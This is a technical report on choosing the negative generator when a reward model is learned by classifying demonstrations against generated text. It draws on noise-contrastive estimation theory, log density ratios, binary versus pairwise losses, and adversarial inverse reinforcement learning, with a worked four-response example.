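# Choosing negative generators for reward learning from demonstrations: what noise-contrastive estimation theory says

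## Learning a reward from demonstrations and generated text

Reward learning from demonstrations uses examples of good answers to build a function that scores a language model's answers. Developers use this function, called a reward model, to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model further. Most reward models learn from people's judgements about which of two or more answers is better, but the method described here doesn't need them. A developer collects good answers, has a language model write answers to the same questions, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's output serves as the reward, and its quality depends heavily on which language model wrote the second set.

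### Prompts, responses and fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Multiplying these probabilities token by token gives the probability of a whole passage. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) uses this to treat a language model as a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks actions. Given a prompt $x$, which is the opening of the text, the model defines a probability distribution over possible responses $y$, the text that follows. Anyone with access to the model can therefore sample responses from it and compute the exact probability it gives to any response, including one that a person wrote.

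A model trained only on web text tends to continue a prompt even when the user wants an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name, then continues with text about a governor, a senator, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

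The simplest training that moves a model from the first behaviour towards the second is supervised fine-tuning. Developers gather demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses worth imitating, and adjust the model to make each next token of those responses more probable. The training of InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), began this way, with GPT-3 and demonstrations from hired labelers. A stronger language model can also supply the demonstrations. The distribution of demonstrated responses given a prompt is called the demonstration distribution, $p_d$. Nobody can write it down, and developers know it only through the examples. The base model is the language model before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model, $p_s$, is the same model afterwards.

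### Why anyone would want a reward as well

Fine-tuning improves a model's responses but doesn't give the developer a separate score for telling good responses from bad ones. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that a reward model, which provides such a score, lets a developer improve answers at inference time by generating several and discarding the weak ones.

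They also describe a weakness of pure imitation. During fine-tuning the model only continues text that the demonstrator wrote, whereas in use it continues its own. An early mistake gives it a context that the demonstrations never covered, which makes further mistakes more likely. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the response's length. Training with an expert's corrections to the model's own output reduces this to linear growth. A learned reward can't replace those corrections, but it does at least score text the model produced.

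Researchers usually learn a reward from preference labels, which are expensive and noisy. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four continuations, and used 60,000 such choices for summarisation. On four-way choices about sentiment and summaries, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, add that some data cannot go to outside annotators at all. Medical records are one example, and they already contain demonstrations in the form of doctors' diagnoses and prescriptions. Logs of experienced customer-support staff are similar.

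Some tasks have plenty of good examples but no practical way of grading new attempts. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) gives experimental protocols and literature reviews as examples, because an expert can recognize a good one but would struggle to write a scoring rule for it. One of the paper's test cases was abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grants, with real abstracts as the demonstrations. The argument for using demonstrations is weaker where none exist yet, because users usually find it harder to write an ideal answer than to pick the better of two, as Sun and van der Schaar concede in their 2025 survey.

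It is fair to ask whether the demonstrations have anything left to give once a model has been fine-tuned on them. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested this with 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, starting from a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A language-model judge compared each trained model with that starting model, and the percentages leave out ties:

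| Training | Win rate, 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate, 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With the larger set, the reward worked well when added to fine-tuning but poorly when it replaced fine-tuning. With 500 demonstrations, the reward alone did better than fine-tuning alone, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The exact numbers deserve little weight because they come from one small model and an automated judge, but they suggest that fine-tuning left some of the information in the demonstrations unused.

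### The procedure

Inverse reinforcement learning is the long-standing problem of recovering a reward from observed behaviour. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the aim as finding a reward under which the expert's behaviour is close to optimal. The version relevant to this report has four steps.

1. Collect demonstrations, each a prompt with a response drawn from $p_d$.
2. Give the same prompts to a language model and sample its responses. These are the negatives, and the model that writes them is the negative generator, $p_n$.
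3. Train a binary classifier to predict, from a prompt and a response, whether the response is a demonstration or a negative.
4. Use the classifier's output as the reward for new responses.

The prompts need to match in the second step, since otherwise the classifier could do well by recognising which topics belong to which pile. For each prompt and response the classifier computes a single number, the logit, which is its estimate of the log odds that the response is a demonstration. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability $D$ between 0 and 1. Training then maximises

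$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_d}[\log D(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_n}[\log(1 - D(x,y))],$$

averaged over prompts. The first term rewards confidence on demonstrations and the second rewards scepticism about negatives. The labels cost nothing, because the developer knows where every response came from.

The classifier can be large or very small. Bou and colleagues used language models of up to 32 billion parameters, restricted to answering with one of two letters. Wiliński and colleagues used logistic regression on eight named features of a response, plus the squares and pairwise products of those features. The features include the response's length and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. A developer can see directly what the smaller classifier rewards, but it can only detect differences that show up in those eight features.

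Papers also differ in which output they use as the reward. Sun and van der Schaar's 2024 paper uses the logit. Wiliński and colleagues use $\log D$, and Bou and colleagues use $D$ itself, which they found more stable in training. All three quantities increase together, so they rank responses identically, but they space the responses differently, which affects reinforcement learning. The logit is the natural one to analyse because, for an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of demonstrations and negatives, it equals $\log(p_d/p_n)$.

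One use of the reward is best-of-N selection, which samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing any model's weights. Wiliński and colleagues tried it with N set to 16, using classifiers that separated GPT-5.1 demonstrations from the output of another model, GPT-OSS-20B. Given a random demonstration and a random negative, the classifiers scored the demonstration higher about 83% of the time for responses meant for adults and 91% for responses meant for children. Ranking one model's responses is a different task, and there the classifiers' top choice beat a randomly chosen response in only 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. The researchers think a plausible explanation is that the 16 candidates all came from the same model and differed little from each other.

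The other use is reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm repeatedly samples responses from a policy and shifts probability towards those that score well. This can push the policy into strange text that scores highly only because the reward model was not trained on anything like it. The standard safeguard uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, over responses drawn from the first distribution, of the log of each response's probability under the first minus the log of its probability under the second. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping the two generally changes it.

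The KL-penalised objective is the average reward minus a constant times the KL divergence from the policy to a fixed model, the reference policy $p_{\text{ref}}$. A larger constant keeps the policy closer to the reference. Ziegler and colleagues used their original language model as the reference. They wanted the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward is valid, to preserve variety, and, in their style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. For InstructGPT, the reference was the fine-tuned model. The reference policy and the negative generator can be different models, but the choice of each affects what the other does.

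### Where the question came up first

The classifier trick was used earlier in statistics. Statisticians often have a formula for how likely outcomes are relative to each other, but lack the constant that would make the probabilities add up to one, because finding it means summing over every possible outcome. Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a model, fails if the constant is treated as just another unknown, since a bigger constant always makes the data look more likely. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) introduced the method of that name, usually shortened to NCE, which avoids this problem. It trains a logistic classifier to separate the real data from artificial data, called noise, drawn from a known distribution. The classifier is built from the model's log density, so training it estimates the missing constant along with the model's other parameters.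 Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, explain that the classifier describes how the data differ from the noise, so anyone who also knows the noise distribution can work out the data distribution.

The negative generator's distribution $p_n$ is the noise distribution in NCE. The noise is only a tool for estimation, so the statistician can pick almost any distribution, but with limited samples the choice affects the accuracy of the result. The question of which noise to use therefore arose first in NCE, and the 2012 paper has a section on it. The paper recommends noise that has a known log density, is easy to sample and resembles the data in some respect, and recommends using as much of it as the computer can handle. A language model easily meets the first two conditions, but how closely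 the noise should resemble the data is harder to settle. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, dispute the widespread assumption that the best noise has the same distribution as the data.

### Four responses to one prompt

Readers can check the later arguments by hand using a small example in which a prompt has only four possible responses. The probabilities below are invented.

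| Response | Demonstrations | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct answer in the demonstrator's style | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| B: correct answer in the model's own style | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| C: wrong answer in assistant format | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D: text that does not answer | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The base model behaves like Lambert's Llama example, only worse, and mostly fails to answer. Fine-tuning fixes nearly all of these failures. The probability of a correct answer (A or B) rises from 10% to 75%, compared with 90% for the demonstrator. The KL divergence from the demonstration distribution to the model falls from about 2.3 to about 0.08 nats. Well-formatted wrong answers remain at 20%, more than twice their rate in the demonstrations.

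The demonstrator also produces A twice as often as B, although both are correct. A high probability under $p_d$ therefore partly reflects the demonstrator's taste, and so will any reward built from demonstrations.

Suppose a developer trains the classifier on this prompt. If the base model generates the negatives, 70% of them don't answer the question, so the classifier can identify most negatives by checking whether the text answers it. If the fine-tuned model generates them, most are correct answers, and B appears exactly as often among them as among the demonstrations. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, but the two classifiers will score A, B, C and D differently, so the developer has to decide which model should write the negatives.

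## Why the trained reward estimates a log density ratio

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 demonstrations for the prompt in the four-response example, and 1,000 negatives from the base model. On average, response A (the correct answer in the demonstrator's style) appears 600 times among the demonstrations and 20 times among the negatives. If we draw a response at random from the combined set and it is an A, the probability that it is a demonstration is 600/620, or about 97%. The odds are 30 to 1, which is the demonstrator's probability of A (0.60) divided by the base model's (0.02). An ideal classifier trained to distinguish the two sets gives the same odds, and its logit is the logarithm of those odds.

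### The answer from Bayes' rule

In general there may be $k$ negatives for each demonstration. Before anyone looks at a response, the odds that it is a demonstration are 1 to $k$. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by how much more probable the response is under $p_d$ than under $p_n$:

$$\frac{P(\text{demonstration} \mid x,y)}{P(\text{negative} \mid x,y)} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{p_d(y|x)}{p_n(y|x)}.$$

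Taking logarithms gives the best possible logit,

$$f^*(x,y) = \log p_d(y|x) - \log p_n(y|x) - \log k.$$

The first two terms are the log density ratio. ("Density" is the general statistical word; for text it just means probability.) With equal numbers of demonstrations and negatives, $\log k$ is zero, and the four responses get these rewards:

| Response | Ratio to base model | Reward, base-model negatives | Ratio to fine-tuned model | Reward, fine-tuned-model negatives |
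|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 3.40 | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| B | 3.75 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.45 | -0.80 | 0.45 | -0.80 |
| D | 0.014 | -4.25 | 0.20 | -1.61 |

B gets a reward of exactly zero against the fine-tuned model because it is equally common in both piles, so drawing a B gives no evidence about which pile it came from. C gets the same reward in both columns because both models produce it 20% of the time. The responses happen to rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between their rewards are very different.

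### Why training gets there

Bayes' rule gives the right output but doesn't show that training produces it. For one prompt, the training objective with $k$ negatives per demonstration is a sum over responses:

$$\sum_y \Big[\, p_d(y|x)\log D(x,y) + k\,p_n(y|x)\log\big(1-D(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

An unrestricted classifier can set $D$ separately for every prompt and response, so we can maximise the sum term by term. Let $a = p_d(y|x)$, $b = k\,p_n(y|x)$ and $u = D(x,y)$. The derivative of $a\log u + b\log(1-u)$ is $a/u - b/(1-u)$, which is zero only at $u = a/(a+b)$. The second derivative is negative everywhere, so this is the maximum. The logit there is $\log(a/b)$, the same expression as from Bayes' rule.

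This argument is best known from generative adversarial networks, where a classifier learns to tell real images from generated ones. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits it to Goodfellow et al. (2014) and uses it to train a text generator.

None of this explains why anyone would want the log ratio as a reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, give a reason in their derivation of generalised self-imitation learning (GSIL). They start from the aim of bringing a policy $\pi$ close to the demonstration distribution, as measured by the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $p_d$. Adding and subtracting $\log p_n$ inside that divergence gives, for each prompt,

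$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_d) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{p_d(y|x)}{p_n(y|x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_n).$$

The right-hand side is an average reward minus a KL penalty, where the reward is the log density ratio. In GSIL, $p_n$ is the language model at the start of the current round of training. Nobody can compute $p_d$, so Xiao and colleagues estimate the ratio by applying Bayes' rule to a classifier's output.

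They also list six losses for estimating the ratio. For five of them (logistic, Brier, exponential, KLIEP and LSIF), the same response-by-response calculation leads to the log ratio. The exception is the hinge loss, whose best score is +1 wherever $a$ exceeds $b$ and -1 wherever $b$ exceeds $a$. That score shows which pile a response is more common in, but not by how much. Against base-model negatives, A and B would get the same hinge score despite ratios of 30 and 3.75. A classifier trained with the hinge loss may still be useful, but its output doesn't estimate a log density ratio.

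### The number of negatives

The term $\log k$ is the same for every prompt and response. With nine negatives per demonstration, every reward in the table falls by $\log 9$, or about 2.20. Best-of-N selection still picks the same response, and reinforcement learning still has the same best policy, since every policy loses the same amount of reward.

Papers handle the constant in different ways. In *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022), the logistic loss already contains the class ratio, so the best function is $\log p - \log q$ with no added constant. Gutmann inverts the odds in his lecture slides, *NCE and its Generalizations*, so the class ratio multiplies the noise density. Xiao and colleagues write $\alpha$ for the ratio of demonstrations to negatives, which is $1/k$, and treat it as a setting to tune. They also raise the density ratio to a power between 0 and 1 to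 trade bias against variance. This shrinks every gap between rewards by the same factor and does not come from Bayes' rule. One of their later reward formulas multiplies by $\alpha$ where their derivation requires dividing by it, which gives the constant the wrong sign.

The constant is harmless only if the reward is the logit. Some developers, including Bou and colleagues, use the probability $D$. With base-model negatives, A and B have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.79 when $k=1$, and 0.77 and 0.29 when $k=9$. The ranking is unchanged, but reinforcement learning also responds to the gap between rewards, which grows from 0.18 to 0.48 for these two correct answers.

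### Training on pairs

Preference-based reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. A developer with demonstrations can use the same loss by pairing each demonstration with a negative for the same prompt and counting the demonstration as the winner. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_d,\; y'\sim p_n}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(x,y)-s(x,y')\big)\big],$$

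where $s$ is the score and $\sigma$ the sigmoid.

Take any two responses $y$ and $y'$. They appear with $y$ as the demonstration at a rate of $p_d(y|x)\,p_n(y'|x)$, and with $y'$ as the demonstration at a rate of $p_d(y'|x)\,p_n(y|x)$. The loss for these two responses depends only on the difference between their scores, and choosing it is the same problem as choosing the logit above, with these two rates as $a$ and $b$. The best difference is therefore

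$$s(x,y)-s(x,y') = \log\frac{p_d(y|x)}{p_n(y|x)} - \log\frac{p_d(y'|x)}{p_n(y'|x)}.$$

The log density ratio satisfies this equation for every pair at once. So does the log density ratio plus any function $c(x)$ of the prompt, because $c(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. In the example with base-model negatives, the pairwise loss makes A's score 4.20 higher than C's, but the loss is the same whether the scores are 3.40 and -0.80 or 103.40 and 99.20. Wiliński and colleagues describe the best pairwise score as one ordered by the log density ratio. The derivation also shows that, for a given prompt, differences in this score equal differences in the log density ratio.

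Comparing one demonstration with several negatives gives the same result. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) proves a general version for a family of losses whose best scores are determined only up to an added function $c(x)$. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) compare a multi-response loss with a binary one for training language models on responses with known rewards. The binary loss determines $c(x)$, but the multi-response loss leaves it free, and they point out that the learned reward of even the best response can then fall during training as long as its lead over the others grows.

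The free function doesn't affect comparisons between responses to one prompt, but it makes scores for different prompts incomparable. A developer who wants to use the same score cutoff for every prompt therefore needs the binary loss. The developer can also check its output, because the average of $p_d/p_n$ over negatives must equal 1 for every prompt. The negatives' probabilities cancel and leave the sum of $p_d$, which is 1. To run the check, the developer can add $\log k$ to the logit, exponentiate, and see whether the average over fresh negatives is close to 1. With base-model negatives this takes many samples, because A supplies 0.60 of the average but makes up only 2% of the negatives.

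### When the binary loss goes wrong

If the classifier can represent any function, both losses recover the log density ratio, and they differ only in $c(x)$. For classifiers with a limited form the difference is larger. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, worked out when each version of NCE is consistent, meaning that its estimate converges to the truth as the data grow. They wanted to estimate a conditional distribution of the form

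$$p(y|x) = \frac{\exp(s(x,y;\theta))}{Z(x;\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for input $x$ add up to one. Their noise distribution doesn't depend on $x$, and they subtract its known logarithm from the score inside the classifier, so that $s$ describes the data alone.

The ranking version, which picks out the real response from a set that also contains $K$ negatives, is consistent if some setting of $\theta$ makes the formula above correct. The binary version also needs the constant $Z$ to be the same for every input. This is hard to satisfy because it adds a constraint for every possible input, while the model has a fixed number of parameters. Both results hold for any number of negatives, even one, given some technical conditions on the parameters.

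Ma and Collins give an example with two equally common inputs and two responses. The true response probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4 for the first input, and 1/2 and 1/2 for the second. The model has one parameter for the 1/4 case and another shared by the other three. It can represent these probabilities, but only with different normalizing constants for the two inputs (4 and 6). With uniform noise, the binary loss fits the shared parameter to the average of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, which is 7/12. The model then estimates the odds between the two responses to the first input as 3 to 7, when the true odds are 1 to 3. More data doesn't fix this. The ranking loss recovers the correct odds because it uses only score differences between responses to the same input.

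One remedy is to give the model a separate offset for each input, but this adds a parameter for every input. When Ma and Collins included these offsets in simulations with 100 to 400 distinct inputs, the binary version's error grew with the number of inputs. Without the offsets, the error was higher still, with a KL divergence from the true distribution of 0.19 to 0.26. The ranking version's error did not depend on the number of inputs.

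The binary loss performed better in Ma and Collins's language-modelling experiments. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the smallest network reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 104.8 with the binary loss and 1,600 negatives, compared with 110.6 with the ranking loss and 111.5 with maximum likelihood. Ma and Collins think the networks were flexible enough to keep the constant roughly the same for all inputs. After they added a penalty that pushes the constant towards 1, the ranking loss did better on the two larger networks, but not on the smallest.

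A reward classifier has the equivalent problem when the true log density ratio is the sum of a function it can represent and a per-prompt offset it can't. A large language model that reads the prompt can probably represent the offset too. A logistic regression on a handful of response features may not be able to, so the pairwise loss is safer there.

### The conditions

The derivation requires the negative generator to give some probability to every response the demonstrator might write, and Ma and Collins assume this explicitly. If $p_n$ is zero where $p_d$ is not, the ratio is infinite and the best logit has no upper limit. Where both are zero, the training data don't constrain the logit. A language model normally gives every string a positive probability, but some sampling methods discard unlikely tokens, which sets the probability of many responses to exactly zero. The $p_n$ in the formula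 is the distribution the developer sampled from, including any such cut-off and any change of temperature. A positive probability can also be too small in practice, because a finite sample of negatives may never contain the responses it applies to.

The prompts for both classes also need to come from the same distribution. If demonstration prompts come from $q_d(x)$ and negative prompts from $q_n(x)$, the best logit gains a term $\log q_d(x) - \log q_n(x)$. This term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change the ranking under an ideal classifier. A mismatch is therefore mainly a problem for real classifiers with limited capacity. The pairwise loss avoids the extra term because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

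The results describe the best logit for unlimited data, and a finite dataset gives only an approximation. Classification accuracy is a poor measure of this approximation, because the two distributions limit how accurate any classifier can be. In the four-response example, a classifier with exactly correct logits is right 90% of the time against base-model negatives but only 57.5% of the time against fine-tuned-model negatives.

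### What a restricted classifier estimates

The remaining condition is that the classifier can represent the log density ratio. Suppose it receives only some features of the response, $z = \phi(x,y)$. If it can compute any function of those features, the earlier derivation still applies, with the distributions of the features replacing those of the text. The logit is then the log of the ratio of $z$'s density among demonstrations to its density among negatives, as Wiliński and colleagues note for their method.

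Suppose the classifier's only feature in the four-response example is whether the answer is correct. Demonstrations are correct 90% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answers are correct 75% of the time, so every correct answer gets a reward of $\log(0.90/0.75)$, or 0.18, and every wrong answer gets $\log(0.10/0.25)$, or -0.92. A and B now have the same reward. The classifier has lost information about the demonstrator's style, which is an improvement if the developer cares only about correctness.

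A logistic model is more restricted again, because its logit must be a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. With equal weight on the two classes, start from a model whose weights and constant are all zero, so that it gives every response a probability of one half. The gradient of the training objective with respect to the weights is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_d}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{p_n}[\phi]\big),$$

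and the gradient with respect to the constant is zero. The objective is concave, so a point with zero gradient is a global maximum. If the average of every feature is the same in both classes, the zero model is therefore optimal and every response gets a logit of zero. Wiliński and colleagues prove this and add that the usual penalty on large weights doesn't change it.

Equal feature averages can hide very large differences between demonstrations and negatives. Suppose every demonstration is 200 tokens long, while half of the negatives have 100 tokens and half have 300. Length alone then identifies every demonstration, but a logistic model with length as its only feature still gives a logit of zero, because both averages are 200. Adding the square of the length as a feature solves the problem here, because the squares average 40,000 for demonstrations and 50,000 for negatives. The squares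 and pairwise products that Wiliński and colleagues use help in the same way, since the zero model is then optimal only if the averages of these features match too.

Developers sometimes restrict a classifier on purpose. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), which applies the same reward to image generators, warns that a classifier could separate the two sets by artifacts unrelated to the properties that matter. Its classifier therefore works on a pretrained model's internal representation instead of the image. The representation determines which differences the reward can include, and choosing it well requires knowledge about quality that the demonstrations alone don't provide.

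### Typical is not the same as good

Even a perfect estimate of the log density ratio measures only how much more likely the demonstrator is than the negative generator to produce a response. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies with a logit reward computed from a teacher's behaviour, describes that reward as "learned teacher-likeness, not ground-truth task success."

A and B are both correct, but against base-model negatives A's ratio is eight times B's. Because of style alone, the demonstrator is twice as likely to write A as B, and the base model is four times as likely to write B as A. Sun and van der Schaar worry about this in real data, where the demonstrator is usually a person or a stronger model. Particular verbs or a particular format may be enough to identify the demonstrator, so the classifier can tell demonstrations from negatives without learning what makes the answers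 good. An answer better than anything the demonstrator would write has a low $p_d$, so it gets a low reward unless the negative generator is even less likely to write it.

The log ratio does measure quality under one assumption, which is that the demonstrator behaves like the negative generator with its probabilities shifted towards better responses:

$$p_d(y|x) \propto p_n(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big),$$

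where $r$ is the true quality and $\alpha$ now sets how strongly quality affects the demonstrator's choices. Taking logs gives $r/\alpha$ plus a constant for each prompt. Chen and colleagues can rely on this because in their problem the target distribution has this form by definition. A developer with demonstrations from people or from another model has no such guarantee. The assumption also depends on the choice of $p_n$. In the example, base-model negatives would make A better than B by about as much as B is better than C (2.08 and 2.12). With fine-tuned-model negatives, the lead of A over B is only about a third of the lead of B over C (0.29 and 0.80). No change of scale reconciles the two, so at most one of these rewards can be measuring quality.

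## When the negative generator cancels and when it stays in the reward

The ideal logit contains $\log p_n$ as well as $\log p_d$. A statistician using noise-contrastive estimation can build the known noise density into the classifier, as Ma and Collins did, so that the logit is

$$s(x,y) - \log p_n(y|x) - \log k,$$

where only the score $s$ is trainable. This matches the ideal logit exactly when $s = \log p_d$. Chehab and colleagues describe the step as putting the model's density in the place of $p_d$ in the ratio. Any noise distribution that covers the demonstrations leads to the same $s$, and the choice of noise affects only how accurately a finite sample estimates it.

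A reward equal to $s$ is a density reward. A reward equal to the whole logit is a ratio reward. Most methods that contrast demonstrations with generated text use the ratio reward or a function of it, and never subtract $\log p_n$. In the four-response example, adding the known $\log p_n$ to either ratio reward gives the same density reward, apart from rounding:

| Response | Ratio reward, base-model negatives | Log probability, base model | Ratio reward, fine-tuned-model negatives | Log probability, fine-tuned model | Density reward |
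|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.40 | -3.91 | 0.29 | -0.80 | -0.51 (log 0.60) |
| B | 1.32 | -2.53 | 0.00 | -1.20 | -1.20 (log 0.30) |
| C | -0.80 | -1.61 | -0.80 | -1.61 | -2.41 (log 0.09) |
| D | -4.25 | -0.36 | -1.61 | -3.00 | -4.61 (log 0.01) |

As they collect more data, two developers who use different negatives will converge on the same density reward but on different ratio rewards, both of which are correct.

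NCE theory's results on good noise compare the accuracy of different estimates of the same quantity. With a ratio reward, changing the negative generator changes the quantity itself. A developer can still use the results to assess how accurately a classifier estimates its own ratio, but not to decide which ratio to use as the reward.

The noise also cancels completely only if $s$ can represent $\log p_d$. Suppose $s$ can depend only on whether an answer is correct, so A and B must share a score. With $\log p_n$ built into the logit and equal numbers of each class, training against the base model gives A and B a shared probability of about 0.37, while training against the fine-tuned model gives about 0.47. Correct answers lead wrong ones by about 2.05 in both cases, but that is a coincidence of these numbers.

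### Computing the subtraction for text

The subtraction requires $\log p_n$ for every response, including the demonstrations. A developer who can run the negative generator can compute these values exactly, but one who gets negatives from a service that returns only text can't do the subtraction and has only the ratio reward.

So many developers can use the density reward, which has the advantage of not depending on the negatives. It can still be a poor reward for text, as simple arithmetic shows.

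Length is one of them. The log probability of a response is a sum over tokens, and every term is zero or negative. If the tokens average -0.5 nats each, a 100-token answer scores -50 and a 300-token answer scores -150. The best and worst responses in the four-response example are only about 4 nats apart, so a difference in length can easily outweigh a difference in quality.

The ratio reward reduces this effect, because $\log p_n$ also falls with length, but doesn't remove it. If the negative generator averages -0.6 nats per token on the same two answers, their ratio rewards are 10 and 30, so the longer answer now scores higher.

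Phrasing causes a similar problem. Suppose the demonstrator gives the correct answer 60% of the time, spread evenly over 20 wordings, and gives one particular wrong answer in a fixed wording 5% of the time. Each correct wording has a probability of 0.03, so the density reward ranks the wrong answer above all of them. Now suppose the negative generator gives the correct answer 30% of the time, spread evenly over the same wordings, and the wrong one 20% of the time. The ratio of demonstrator to generator probability is 2 for each correct wording and 0.25 for the wrong answer. The correct answer now ranks higher because both probabilities are divided by the same 20 wordings, which cancels in the ratio.

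Precision is also a problem. For a long response, $s$ and $\log p_n$ might both be around -300, while the useful difference between them is a few nats. A 1% error in $s$ is then 3 nats, which is more than A's lead over B in either ratio reward. A network that outputs one number per response is unlikely to predict such values well, so the natural choice for $s$ is the log probability from a second, trainable language model.

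### Inverse reinforcement learning with a known generator

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) makes the same subtraction to recover a reward from behaviour. It starts from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a demonstrator produces a sequence of actions $\tau$ with probability $\exp(-c(\tau))/Z$, where $c$ is an unknown cost and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A response is such a sequence, with one token per action.

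The classifier in a generative adversarial network (GAN) is usually unrestricted, but Finn and colleagues fix its form. If $q$ is the generator's known density, the logit is

$$-c(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau).$$

The best classifier then has $\exp(-c)/Z = p_d$, whatever the generator is, so the negative cost is a density reward, up to the constant $\log Z$. (The paper's later section on energy-based models prints the energy with the wrong sign in this formula.) Finn and colleagues treat $\log Z$ as a single trainable bias. With many prompts, $\log Z$ can differ between prompts, and Ma and Collins found that the binary loss can fail in that case.

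The generator also learns. Its loss is the average cost minus the generator's entropy, which is the average of $-\log q$ and measures how varied its output is. The entropy term is why $\log p_d$ can be a sensible reward despite the problems above. A policy that maximises the average of $\log p_d$ alone would write A every time. With the entropy added at a weight of exactly one, the best policy matches the demonstrator, writing A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. Best-of-N selection has no entropy term, so it favours the most probable candidate.

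Finn and colleagues acknowledge the objection that, if the generator's density is available, a developer could fit the generator to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood and skip the classifier. For text, this is supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's log probability estimates $\log p_d$, and subtracting another model's log probability gives a ratio reward without a classifier.

Their answer is that a model without the capacity to represent the demonstrations exactly will, under maximum likelihood, spread probability over everything they contain, including the gaps between good responses. A cost function doesn't have to generate anything, so it is easier to make flexible. A generator trained against it concentrates on responses that the cost function rates as probable. This is a reason to expect better but less varied samples, though only if the score represents $p_d$ better than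 the fine-tuned model can.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the subtraction to one action at a time. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy $\pi$ on simulated robots and uses its behaviour as the negatives. Translated to text, the logit for token $y_t$ after the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ is

$$s(x,y_{<t},y_t) - \log \pi(y_t|x,y_{<t}).$$

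AIRL trains the policy on the whole logit and keeps $s$ as the reward. The logit summed over a response is the score plus the same entropy bonus as before. (The paper's background section reverses the sign of the policy's reward, but the appendix gives the correct sign.)

Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the classifier can only guess. The logit is then zero everywhere, and $s$ equals the demonstrator's log probability for each token. A ratio reward against that policy would be zero for all four responses, while the density reward would still rank them A, B, C, D. Fu and colleagues say this is why generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method with an unrestricted classifier, doesn't produce a usable reward.

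Fu and colleagues also compared their method, AIRL, with Finn and colleagues' version, which scores whole trajectories. On a simulated swimmer, AIRL scored 139.1, close to the expert's 141.1, while the whole-trajectory version scored -10.6, close to the -11.5 of random movement. Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to high variance and overfitting. Both versions subtract the known log probability, so the subtraction isn't the cause. The result comes from robots with 50 demonstrations, and text may behave differently, but it is a reason to be wary of fitting one density score to a long response.

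Another set of experiments tested whether a learned reward still works when the environment changes. In a maze whose walls had moved, rewards that scored each action led the agent back to its old route, which was now blocked. Such a reward is the demonstrator's log probability, so it favours repeating the demonstrator's actions over achieving the demonstrator's goal.

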